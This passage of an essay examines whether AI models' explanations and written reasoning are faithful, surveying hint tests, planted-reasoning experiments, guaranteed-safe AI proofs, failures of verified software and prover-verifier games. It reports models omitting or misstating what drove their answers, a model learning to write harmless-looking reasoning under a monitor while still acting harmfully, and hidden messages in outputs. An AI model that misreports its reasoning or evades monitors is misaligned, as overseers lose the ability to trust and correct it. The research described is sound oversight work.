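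Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successes capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The interpretability illusions found in other networks are a risk here too. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three other language models and proposed that they add by a version of the "clock" method, which Nanda and colleagues had found in a much smaller network. Perhaps those models add differently from Claude, or perhaps Lindsey's team and Kantamneni and Tegmark have described similar computations in different terms. Neither account involves carrying a 1, so the case against Claude's explanation is stronger than the case for any particular replacement.

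### Reasoning written before the answer

Claude explained the sum after answering, so the explanation can't have influenced the answer. Language models can also write out their reasoning before answering, which researchers call *chain of thought*, and developers train *reasoning models* to do this at length. The model reads its own text as it writes, so the text may be part of how it reaches the answer.

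Lindsey and colleagues traced one case in which Claude's written steps matched the graph of its computation. To work out the square root of 0.64, Claude found the square root of 64. In another problem, it had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user mentioned having got 4 by hand. Claude can't compute that cosine directly. The graph shows that it worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then gave as the cosine. (With the angle in radians, the cosine is about 0.755.) When the researchers changed the user's answer, Claude's reasoning ended at the new one. In the square root problem, it always reached 8, whatever the user suggested.

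Tracing a prompt takes an hour or two when it works, and requires access to the model's internals. Most tests of written reasoning are easier to run. The experimenter asks a question, asks it again with a hint towards one of the answers, and picks out the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. If the reasoning in those cases doesn't mention the hint, it has left out something that changed the answer.

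Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this kind on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They wrote prompts with example questions whose right answers were always in the same position. The models then favoured that position on new questions, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. Their written reasoning never mentioned the pattern, and when the favoured answer was wrong, it still gave detailed arguments for it.

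Unlike those models, the two that Yanda Chen and colleagues tested in 2025 were reasoning models. The tests used six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had followed one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026) that reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length was not a sign that an explanation was candid.

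Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced the answer, models acknowledged it at rates ranging from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was about 54 per cent for a suggestion from the user. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

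These rates are less exact than they look. When Young classified the same 10,276 answers in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that nobody can observe faithfulness directly, so every test uses a proxy, and the proxies can disagree.

Many reasoning models produce a long "thinking" text and then a shorter answer for the user, and it also matters which of these a person reads. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had influenced. In 55.4 per cent of them, the model acknowledged the hint only in the thinking text, and in 11.8 per cent it didn't acknowledge the hint in either text. Someone reading only the final answers would have found an acknowledgement in about a third of them.

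### Is written reasoning an explanation?

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude from such results that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They also describe faults other than leaving out a hint. For example, a model working out the perimeter of a triangle might write that the longest side is 16, then use the correct length, 13, a few lines later without comment. Anyone who followed the written steps would get the wrong answer, so the model must have done something it didn't write down.

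Barez and colleagues also checked how much other researchers rely on this text. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought, and found that 21.7 per cent built a method or a safety argument that would fail if the text did not reflect the model's computation. Among medical papers, 14 out of 35 did. They still recommend the text for communication and monitoring, but say that anyone who uses it to explain a model should also report tests of how faithful the text is.

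Zaman and Srivastava reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Suppose a hint points to answer C, and the model writes three true facts about biology that favour C. The facts may have contributed to the answer along with the hint, in which case the explanation is true but leaves out the hint. They found that many of the texts that failed a hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. For some models, more than half did.

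This is a fair criticism of anyone who takes a rate of 25 per cent to mean that 75 per cent of the reasoning is invented. But the tests count only cases where the hint changed the answer. In those cases, an explanation that leaves out the hint will mislead a reader who wants to know what the model would have said without it, even if every sentence is true.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests that kind of knowledge directly. In one of its tasks, a model reads a patient's details, answers whether the patient has heart disease, and explains why. A second model then predicts the first model's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If the second model is right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 points of error, so it scores 30 per cent.

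Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations scored between 11 and 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger, which suggests that models have some information about themselves that an observer lacks. The results were similar when Mayne and colleagues used the model's written reasoning instead of the explanation meant for the user.

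However, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, explaining that its principle is not to take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

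Mayne and colleagues' test is close to Woodward's "what if things had been different?" standard, and it provides the best evidence so far that these explanations contain real information. But it would not have shown that Claude's account of the sum was false. Anyone can predict that Claude will answer 94 to 36 + 58, with or without an explanation, so a false description of the method would not change the score.

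### When a model has to write things down

Claude could add 36 and 59 without writing anything. In 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues argued that written reasoning is more informative when a task is too hard to do without writing. A language model passes each word through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence. If a task needs more steps, the text becomes part of the computation, because the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person needs paper to multiply two long numbers.

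*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) supports part of this by measuring how much each written step changes the chance of the model's final answer. Wrong answers were rarely settled from the start (12.4 per cent of the time for a reasoning model and 1 to 3 per cent for the others). On questions with a hint, usually no step made much difference, presumably because the hint had already settled the answer. The results of the hint tests may therefore apply mainly to cases where the model had little need to reason. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts errors into the reasoning to see whether they carry through to what follows. According to its subtitle, task difficulty shapes the causal role of the text.

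Even when the text affects the model's answer, a reader may not be able to tell which parts matter. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* also tested whether AI judges could pick out the steps that mattered, and even the larger ones did poorly. Young points to an older result that models can hide information in text that looks ordinary to people. Training can make this worse. Barez and colleagues describe work by Baker and colleagues in which developers penalised a model when a monitor found bad intentions in its reasoning. The model learned to write harmless-looking reasoning but still behaved harmfully.

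The most direct way to test whether a model's thinking text affects its answer is to change that text. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models 50 questions that called for lists with an expected name, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. The expected name appeared more than 99 per cent of the time when they didn't interfere. They then planted a sentence in the model's thinking text, as if the model had written it, with a reason to leave Einstein out. The extreme version gave hatred of humans as the reason, and the plausible version said that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Afterwards they asked the model why Einstein wasn't on the list.

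| Model | Planted reason | Lists that still had the expected name | Replies that admitted the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Extreme | 26.4% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Plausible | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | Extreme | 8.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | Plausible | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Extreme | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plausible | 13.9% | 14.2% |

The planted text clearly changed the lists, so these models were not just justifying answers they had already chosen. But when asked, they mostly gave another reason, such as wanting a diversity of fields. The researchers seem to have put the follow-up question to every sample, including those where the name had stayed on the list, which would understate the rates of admission. If so, DeepSeek-R1 may have admitted the plausible reason in as many as 63 per cent of the cases where the name was dropped, but the extreme reason in only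 about 7 per cent.

A model's own reasoning rarely contains anything as strange as the planted sentence. Still, the experiment suggests that the text a model writes before answering is better evidence about the answer than the explanation it gives afterwards.

### Mere rationalisation?

A *rationalisation* gives good-sounding reasons that played no part in the decision. Before chatbots began to explain themselves, philosophers and computer scientists had already objected that after-the-fact explanations of AI systems were rationalisations. Fleisher, who defends LIME against this objection, rejects the assumption that an explanation probably provides little understanding if it works differently from the system and sometimes gives a different output.

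Good scientific models have both of these faults. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they didn't affect one another. They do, and the law gives wrong answers under some conditions, but a student who learns it understands something true about gases. The student even learns from the omission that these interactions hardly matter under ordinary conditions. LIME similarly gives no weight to features of a case that barely affect the system's decision on similar cases.

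The reply works for LIME partly because LIME fits its equation to the system's actual behaviour. Claude's account of carrying had no comparable connection to how Claude adds. An idealisation in Fleisher's sense, such as the gas law, leaves out factors that make little difference. The explanations in the hint tests are also poor candidates for idealisation because they left out what had decided the answer.

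Some self-explanations may still qualify. Fleisher says that people should judge such models as they judge scientific ones, by how well they match the evidence and predict new cases. Mayne and colleagues, who compare a model's explanations of itself to LIME, have started to test this, and many of the explanations pass to some degree. Barez and colleagues accept the principle too, citing Fleisher to say that written reasoning could be faithful without listing every computation if it works as an idealised model of the causes. They disagree with the optimists mostly about whether today's written reasoning meets this standard.

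Fleisher does not extend this tolerance to everything. If a bank tells a loan applicant that it rejected them because their income was too low, that must be the actual reason for the decision. Otherwise, the bank has not given the applicant the explanation it owes them, however sensible the stated reason sounds.

### An argument for the answer, or a report on the model

People read a model's reasoning either to check its answer or to learn how it reached that answer, and tests of faithfulness bear mainly on the second purpose. Someone who wants to know whether 36 + 59 is 95 can treat Claude's explanation as an argument, which would be just as sound if Claude had guessed the answer or copied it. Similarly, Lean's kernel checks a proof regardless of how anyone found it. But someone who wants to know how Claude adds has to treat the same explanation as a report of what Claude did, and correct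 arithmetic doesn't show that the report is accurate.

The cosine problem shows that an argument can also fail by itself. A reader with a calculator could find that the cosine isn't 0.8 without knowing that Claude had worked backwards from the user's answer. If Claude had written, "I can't compute this, so I'll assume you're right," it would have reported accurately how it got the answer, even though its argument for that answer would have been very weak.

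Barez and colleagues don't keep the two purposes fully apart. One of their four conditions for faithfulness is that the reasoning be sound. They say this isn't a strict requirement, since a model may itself reason badly, but then describe the four conditions as jointly necessary. Requiring soundness in a report seems to be a mistake, because a faithful account of bad reasoning has to describe the bad reasoning. A report must meet their other three conditions: the steps affect the answer, the answer depends on them, and the text leaves out no critical cause.

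Treating the text as an argument avoids the problem of faithfulness only when the reader can check everything that matters, as is often possible in mathematics. It may not be possible in medicine. If a doctor suggests a diagnosis, a model swayed by the suggestion might list five symptoms that support it and leave out two that don't. A reader could confirm all five from the patient's notes and still reach the wrong conclusion. To find the problem, the reader would have to search the notes for what the model left out, or know that the doctor's suggestion influenced it.

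Developers mostly reward the text for helping the model reach answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a chain of thought is usually tested by whether the answer is right, and that a model can reach the right answer without following the steps it wrote down. People then read the text as a report of how the model reached its answer, though training never checked it as one. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tests faithfulness with Mayne and colleagues' prediction test. It also measures *monitorability*, which is whether a monitor that reads only the reasoning can tell that something has influenced the answer.

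Anthropic says that seeing into a model's mechanisms lets people check "whether it's worthy of our trust". Anyone who relied on the model's own account for this check would first need evidence that the account is faithful, and developers publish only some of that evidence. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI each report some tests, but they use different methods. Google DeepMind has studied faithfulness in research papers but does not systematically report such tests in its safety reports.

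## Formal safety guarantees and the world they describe

If people can't rely on an AI system's account of itself, they could instead demand a proof about what the system will do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes requiring such proofs for AI systems that could cause serious harm. The paper argues that testing alone doesn't justify enough confidence in these systems, because testers can miss faults that users or attackers later find. It notes that users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation.

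On their proposal, a *guaranteed safe* system comes with three things:

- A *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification*, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world that the model describes, or at least a reliable upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

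The AI system itself can remain a black box. Typically it would propose an action, and the action would go ahead only if the verifier approved it.

### Stopping in time

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when it detects a stationary lorry 30 metres ahead. The world model is that the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. The specification is that the car stops before it reaches the lorry. The proof is short:

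1. A car with speed v and deceleration a travels v²/2a before it stops.
2. Here, that is 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres.
3. The gap is 30 metres, so the car stops 5 metres short of the lorry.

On a wet road, the same brakes might slow the car by only 4 metres per second every second. It would then need 50 metres to stop, and would hit the lorry at about 45 km/h. The proof is still valid, and a machine would accept it again, because it only shows what happens if the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. But the guarantee has failed, for the same reason that the installer's argument failed when the sensor read low.

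In the model, the brakes also act instantly. If they took 0.3 seconds to act, the car would travel 6 metres before it began to slow down and would need 31 metres in total to stop, so it would hit the lorry even on a dry road.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this kind of failure. Their definition requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible. The dry-road model did not meet that standard. But the verifier works only within the model, so judging whether the model meets the standard requires other evidence.

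### Provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make stronger claims in *Provably safe systems*. In the subtitle, they call such systems "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can).

Tegmark and Omohundro reason that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. A proof is also easy to check, even if it was very hard to find. So people could require every powerful program to carry a proof that it meets their specification, and build chips that won't run any program without one. People wouldn't need to trust the AI system that wrote the program. They would apply the same rule to drones, DNA synthesis machines and the factories that make the chips. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said that AGI without at least quantitative safety bounds should be illegal.

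In the talk, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example, a neural network that had learned to add. An automatic tool turned what the network had learned into a Python program. The researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including numbers not in the training data. A right answer was easy to define, as it was in the compact proofs about networks that pick out the largest number.

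"Don't drive humanity extinct" is much harder to specify, and Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with simpler requirements, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Even a system that meets such a requirement can be unsafe. Tegmark and Omohundro recall that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A lock that provably opened only for the correct code would have been little safer, because anyone might have guessed the code.

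"Provably impossible" means impossible in the model used for the proof. In a model that assumes a dry road, for example, it may be provably impossible for a car to hit a lorry, even if the real car could hit it on a wet road. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a safety proof might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that current physics is accurate enough in the conditions where today's AI systems operate. This seems right, but it does little to close the gap between the model and the world, because a model can leave out things that current physics explains, such as cars skidding in the rain.

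### The quarrel over program proofs

Computer scientists were already arguing about proofs of this kind in the 1970s. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read its proof, taught it, simplified it and used the result elsewhere, not because a formal proof exists. In their view, any of these activities can expose a mistake.

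De Millo, Lipton and Perlis thought proofs about programs were too long and dull for anyone to discuss. They imagined a programmer who puts a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". Even if the proof is correct, the programmer doesn't know how the program will behave outside the conditions it covers.

Proof assistants resolve the complaint about length, since a small kernel can check 20,000 lines, or 17 million, without anyone reading them. In a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*, Omohundro says that the 1979 paper by De Millo, Lipton and Perlis set computer science back by decades, and he blames its attitude for today's insecure software. But a kernel can't check whether the specification matches what people wanted. Experts in number theory had vetted the definition used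 for the Riemann hypothesis, and that vetting is much the sort of social process that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had in mind. A safety specification for one company's product is unlikely to get as much attention.

James Fetzer argued in 1988 that a proof can cover an algorithm but not a running program. His argument would apply even if everyone had read the proof. Suppose a program stores a 0 in memory and reads it back a moment later. One can prove that it will read 0 on an abstract machine, where memory by definition keeps its contents until the program changes them. But only experience can support the claim that a physical computer's memory chip does the same.

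Some memory chips break this rule, because repeatedly reading one row of cells can flip bits in a neighbouring row, an effect called *rowhammer*. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have used physical weaknesses in hardware against formally verified systems.

Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal calling Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous", and complained that he was attacking claims that people who verify programs do not make. The logician Jon Barwise replied that the same gap exists throughout applied mathematics. An engineer's calculation about a bridge is also about a model of the bridge, and nobody concludes from this that engineers should stop calculating. Barwise and the ten scientists all accepted Fetzer's main point but denied that it makes verification useless.

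Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending the proofs to the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a version in which sensors, memory devices and processors each come with a physics-based proof that they meet their specification, and reveal any tampering. This would deal with rowhammer if the model of the chip included it. Someone would still have to establish that the factory had made the chip as designed, but engineers can test that claim far more thoroughly than a vague claim that the whole system is safe.

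### Where verified systems went wrong

Several teams have looked for faults in systems that already had proofs. The best-known case is CompCert, a compiler that translates C code into instructions for a processor. Its proof shows that the translation preserves the program's meaning. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues generated random C programs, ran them through several compilers, and looked for cases where the results differed.

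"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs. About six years of processor time spent testing CompCert, a compiler with a formal proof of correctness, revealed none of the middle-stage translation bugs found in every other compiler tested. Testing did find some faults in CompCert's first stage, which the proof did not cover. Another fault involved a PowerPC instruction that has room for only a 16-bit number. CompCert sometimes produced a number that was too big because its formal description of the processor left out the limit.

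In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three *distributed systems*, in which several computers work together over a network. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. None was in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the protocols to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools.

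A verifier might prove that no small change to an image's pixels can alter a neural network's answer. But such proofs often treat the network's arithmetic as exact, while real computers round their results. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 comes to 0, because the format can't represent 16,777,217. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard searched for images close to the limit of what a verifier would accept. They found some that the verifier had accepted as safe, but the running network got slightly altered versions of them wrong.

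| System | What the proof was about | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert | The later stages of translation | The unverified first stage; the description of the processor |
| Distributed systems | The protocols and the code that carries them out | Mostly the connections to the network and disk; also specifications and tools |
| Image classifiers | The network's output in exact arithmetic | Rounding by the computer |
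| Programs attacked by rowhammer | The program on an ideal machine | The memory chips |

Verification clearly helped, since the parts the proofs covered had unusually few faults. The testers also learned from it where to look. The 16 bugs in the distributed systems came from assumptions that someone could have listed and tested separately.

Verified software also did well in a research programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI* (2026), recounts that verified components, such as the core of the seL4 operating system, withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. But software that survives years of ordinary use or a determined human attack may still be vulnerable to a much more capable AI system. Tegmark and Omohundro expect malicious AGIs to find and exploit any weakness that no proof rules out. If so, weaknesses just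 outside what a proof covers would be an obvious target.

### Dickson's critique

The systems in those studies operate in a human-designed world of files, networks and chips. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that most of the dangers people fear from AI involve things far harder to model, such as human bodies and societies.

One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that the design of its landing computer had no bugs for any permitted input. They didn't prove that the rover would land, or even that the computer would keep working if a transistor was defective. About half of all missions to Mars have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for around 20 per cent of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80 per cent of it.

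Biology is even harder. Dickson argues that the only precise way to predict whether a new virus would harm people is to simulate the virus and a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, exceptionally simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need detailed data about the body it started from. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared the required biological knowledge to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

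Dickson also asks how someone who receives a proof about a machine can know that it is about the machine in front of them. A DNA synthesiser could have a hidden back door or a manufacturing defect that the proof's description leaves out. With a chatbot on the internet, the user can't inspect the hardware at all. Dickson concludes that any guarantee would need continual physical inspections. Ammann, who defends guaranteed safe AI, also lists this problem among the questions that the UK's research programme still has to answer.

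Some of Dickson's criticisms apply more to Tegmark and Omohundro than to the 2024 proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues. Dickson says, for example, that supporters of formal methods hope to guarantee failure rates of zero. Martínez Suñé replies that the proposal doesn't depend on this, since a specification can limit the probability of harm.

### Cautious models

Ammann's main reply to Dickson is that a world model must be accurate but need not be precise. A model that gives the temperature of a machine only as "less than 50 degrees" is very imprecise, but a proof can rely on it if the temperature never reaches 50.

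The braking model could be cautious in the same way. It might specify only that the brakes take up to half a second to act and then slow the car by between 4 and 8 metres per second every second. In the worst case, a car at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) covers 10 metres before it starts to slow down and another 50 while braking, so the verifier would approve this speed only with a gap of at least 60 metres. With a gap of 30 metres, the limit would be about 49 km/h.

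This guarantee holds on wet and dry roads, but not on ice, where the car might need 200 metres or more to stop. A model that allowed for ice everywhere would make the car drive very slowly all summer. Other drivers may also pull into a 60-metre gap and halve it. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue against relying on test drives because people might drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them. The same problem applies to their own world models, because using an AI system can change the world that its model describes.

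Ammann suggests a cautious model for guaranteeing that a virus can't infect people. It would compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and check whether any pair would let the virus in. This wouldn't require simulating a whole body, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann admits that it is beyond current capabilities. The guarantee would also cover only the virus getting into human cells. It wouldn't cover one of Dickson's examples, DNA that someone inserts directly into a cell, which could do harm without passing through the membrane.

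Omohundro proposes that a biosafety board list the sequences a DNA synthesiser may make. The proof would then show only that the machine makes nothing else. This is far more practical, but it leaves the board to decide, without a proof, the hard question of which sequences are safe. It is also a weaker guarantee than the one in the 2023 paper, which said that biochemical design AI would not synthesise designs "unless they were provably safe for humans".

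### Bounds on the model's errors

Users of a world model can try to allow for the possibility that it is wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If a proof covers n steps, and the chance that the model is wrong at any step is at most ε, the system should meet the specification in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a thousand, the guaranteed probability of safety is 99 per cent over 10 steps but only 37 per cent over 1,000. A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes. The true risk may be much lower, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to an accident, but the proof can't establish that.

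A company could sensibly estimate ε by comparing the model's predictions with records of real journeys, but the guarantee would then depend partly on the kind of test evidence the proposal was meant to go beyond. The estimate would also be least reliable in new conditions.

Supporters would also monitor the system while it runs and switch to a simpler backup controller if its surroundings stop matching the model. One commenter on Ammann's post calls monitoring an excellent idea, but says it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This is a little unfair, because the guarantee always depended on the model matching the system's surroundings, and monitoring checks whether it still does.

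Monitoring works only if the warning comes early enough. If a car detects ice only when it brakes for a lorry, a backup controller that uses the same brakes can't save it. Ammann describes a design that is meant to prevent this by letting the main controller act only while the backup could still bring the system to safety. But someone has to calculate when that is possible, using a model of the brakes and the road.

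### Narrow domains

Ammann agrees with the critics that guarantees won't work everywhere. They suit non-chaotic systems that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. Ammann doesn't think they are a promising way to make chatbots safe, since natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally.

Even in a narrow area, a very capable system might smuggle out information in its answers. If 1,024 timetables all met a railway's specification, the system could choose among them to send a hidden 10-bit message. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only acceptable one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so its response conveys at most one bit.

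The same commenter objects that advocates choose closed, well-understood domains when they discuss what is feasible, but point to the dangers of powerful AI in general when they argue that guarantees are necessary. Ammann replies that many narrow applications could add up, especially if they protected critical infrastructure from rogue people and AI systems. This is a good reason to do the work, but it doesn't support the claim that proof is the only path to controllable AGI, because people would still use general-purpose systems in many places that the proofs don't cover.

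### What Safeguarded AI has produced

The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is testing these ideas in a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first and Ammann leads now. It originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in areas like energy networks and clinical trials under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In April 2025, nine teams received funding to work on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

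The plan has changed a lot since then. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme dropped an £18 million project to develop specialised AI because ordinary frontier models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of the work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann adds that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

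By late 2026 the programme had produced theory, models and tools in development, but ARIA reports no AI system operating under the kind of guarantee it first planned. ARIA says the 22 theory projects are meant to lead to a single document that defines languages for world models, specifications and proofs. One applied team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of what they do, and begun to test products with companies. The latest additions listed in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* are eight cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million and range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so more may follow.

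Moving to cybersecurity narrows the gap between the model and the world, because programs interact mostly with other software and hardware that people designed, but faults in verified systems show that the gap remains. ARIA's rules allow for this by requiring teams to give machine-checked proofs of key security properties and state the assumptions and kinds of attack that the proofs cover. A separate team then attacks the finished system. Anyone who uses the software can therefore see what the proofs leave out and has some evidence about how much it matters.

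### What people still have to understand

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers by the strength of their guarantees, and the top level requires a proof short enough for people to read and understand. But they say in a footnote that the level below is enough when there is a formal proof. People then need to understand only the proof checker, which can be a few hundred lines long.

Under the proposal, people can accept a proof without understanding it, but they must be able to trust that the world model supplying its premises is correct. The model therefore "ideally should be interpretable and understandable". The proposal ranks a world model that human experts have fully audited well above a black-box simulator.

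There is a good argument that understanding the model of the world is easier than understanding the AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the rules of chess are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. Similarly, the formula for stopping distances is far simpler than the neural network that drives the car. A reader who understands the formula can work out what would happen on a wet road.

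The argument is weaker when the world model has to include people. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate. They suggest listing what a person might do instead of predicting what they will do. For example, a model might assume that every pedestrian can move in any direction at up to 3 metres per second. Anyone can understand and criticise that rule, but a car that allowed for the worst case would drive slowly in a crowded street.

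Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, then accurate world models must be possible. That may be so, but it doesn't follow that people could audit those models, since an AI system might have an accurate model that nobody can read.

AI systems may also write many of the models that people are supposed to audit. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs much sooner than with models of the world, and developments in mathematics in 2026 have confirmed the prediction about proofs. In the plan for the programme, Ammann notes that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends increasingly on specifications and assumptions, "exactly the artifacts humans need to understand and audit carefully". The programme is therefore funding tools to help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases in them. The goal is for a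 small team to oversee a much larger number of AI agents.

*The Wandering Must Continue* argues that when a certified system fails, the useful question is what the model left out, and that mathematicians have the training to ask it. Mathematical training would help an auditor follow the model, but the auditor also needs to know about the thing it describes. For example, a mathematician could understand every line of the stopping-distance proof without thinking to ask whether the model accounts for rain.

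## What human readers do with explanations

Auditors of a world model, judges of a debate and people who ask a chatbot about their health all have to decide whether to accept what they read. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied how readers respond to explanations, mostly in experiments on students and paid workers who had a few minutes for each question. Some experiments measure whether readers catch mistakes, others whether they feel that they understand, and others whether they follow the AI's advice. An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another.

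### Training a model to be checkable

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to make a model's solutions *legible*, meaning easy for a reader to check. They used school maths problems with known answers, and had two models play a *prover-verifier game*:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the main experiment its training took about a thousandth of the computing power of the larger model's.
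2. The larger model, the prover, receives a problem and one of two roles. The *helpful* prover earns points for correct solutions that convince the verifier. The *sneaky* prover earns points for incorrect solutions that convince it.
3. The prover's new solutions go into the verifier's training data for the next round, so a trick that worked once stops working.

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) includes a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, which makes him 45. After one round of training, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. After three rounds, it wrote that Shawna is 3 × 5 = 15 and her father is 5 × 15 = 75. Anyone who checks the arithmetic will catch the first mistake. The arithmetic in the second solution is correct, so a reader has to go back to the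 question to see that Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, not five.

To see whether people benefited too, the researchers gave 75 paid checkers 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected 15,983 judgements. Training a prover only to get the right answer made its solutions long and, eventually, almost unintelligible. People made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from a less heavily trained model. After the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those from before the training, although the prover now solved more problems.

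The game produced only about half of the accuracy gain that came from training for right answers alone, a shortfall Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the difference at 60 per cent accuracy against 80 per cent.

The abstract of the 2024 paper also reports that people got worse at checking the sneaky prover's solutions as training progressed. This finding comes from a pilot with ten checkers, who saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice may have affected the result. Kirchner and colleagues say in the body of the paper that the pilot was potentially flawed, but the abstract doesn't mention this.

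Legibility, as the paper uses the term, lets a reader verify a solution "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it". According to the paper, high-stakes settings need correctness more than understanding. The experiment therefore measured only how accurately and quickly people judged solutions, and did not test whether they could solve a similar problem afterwards.

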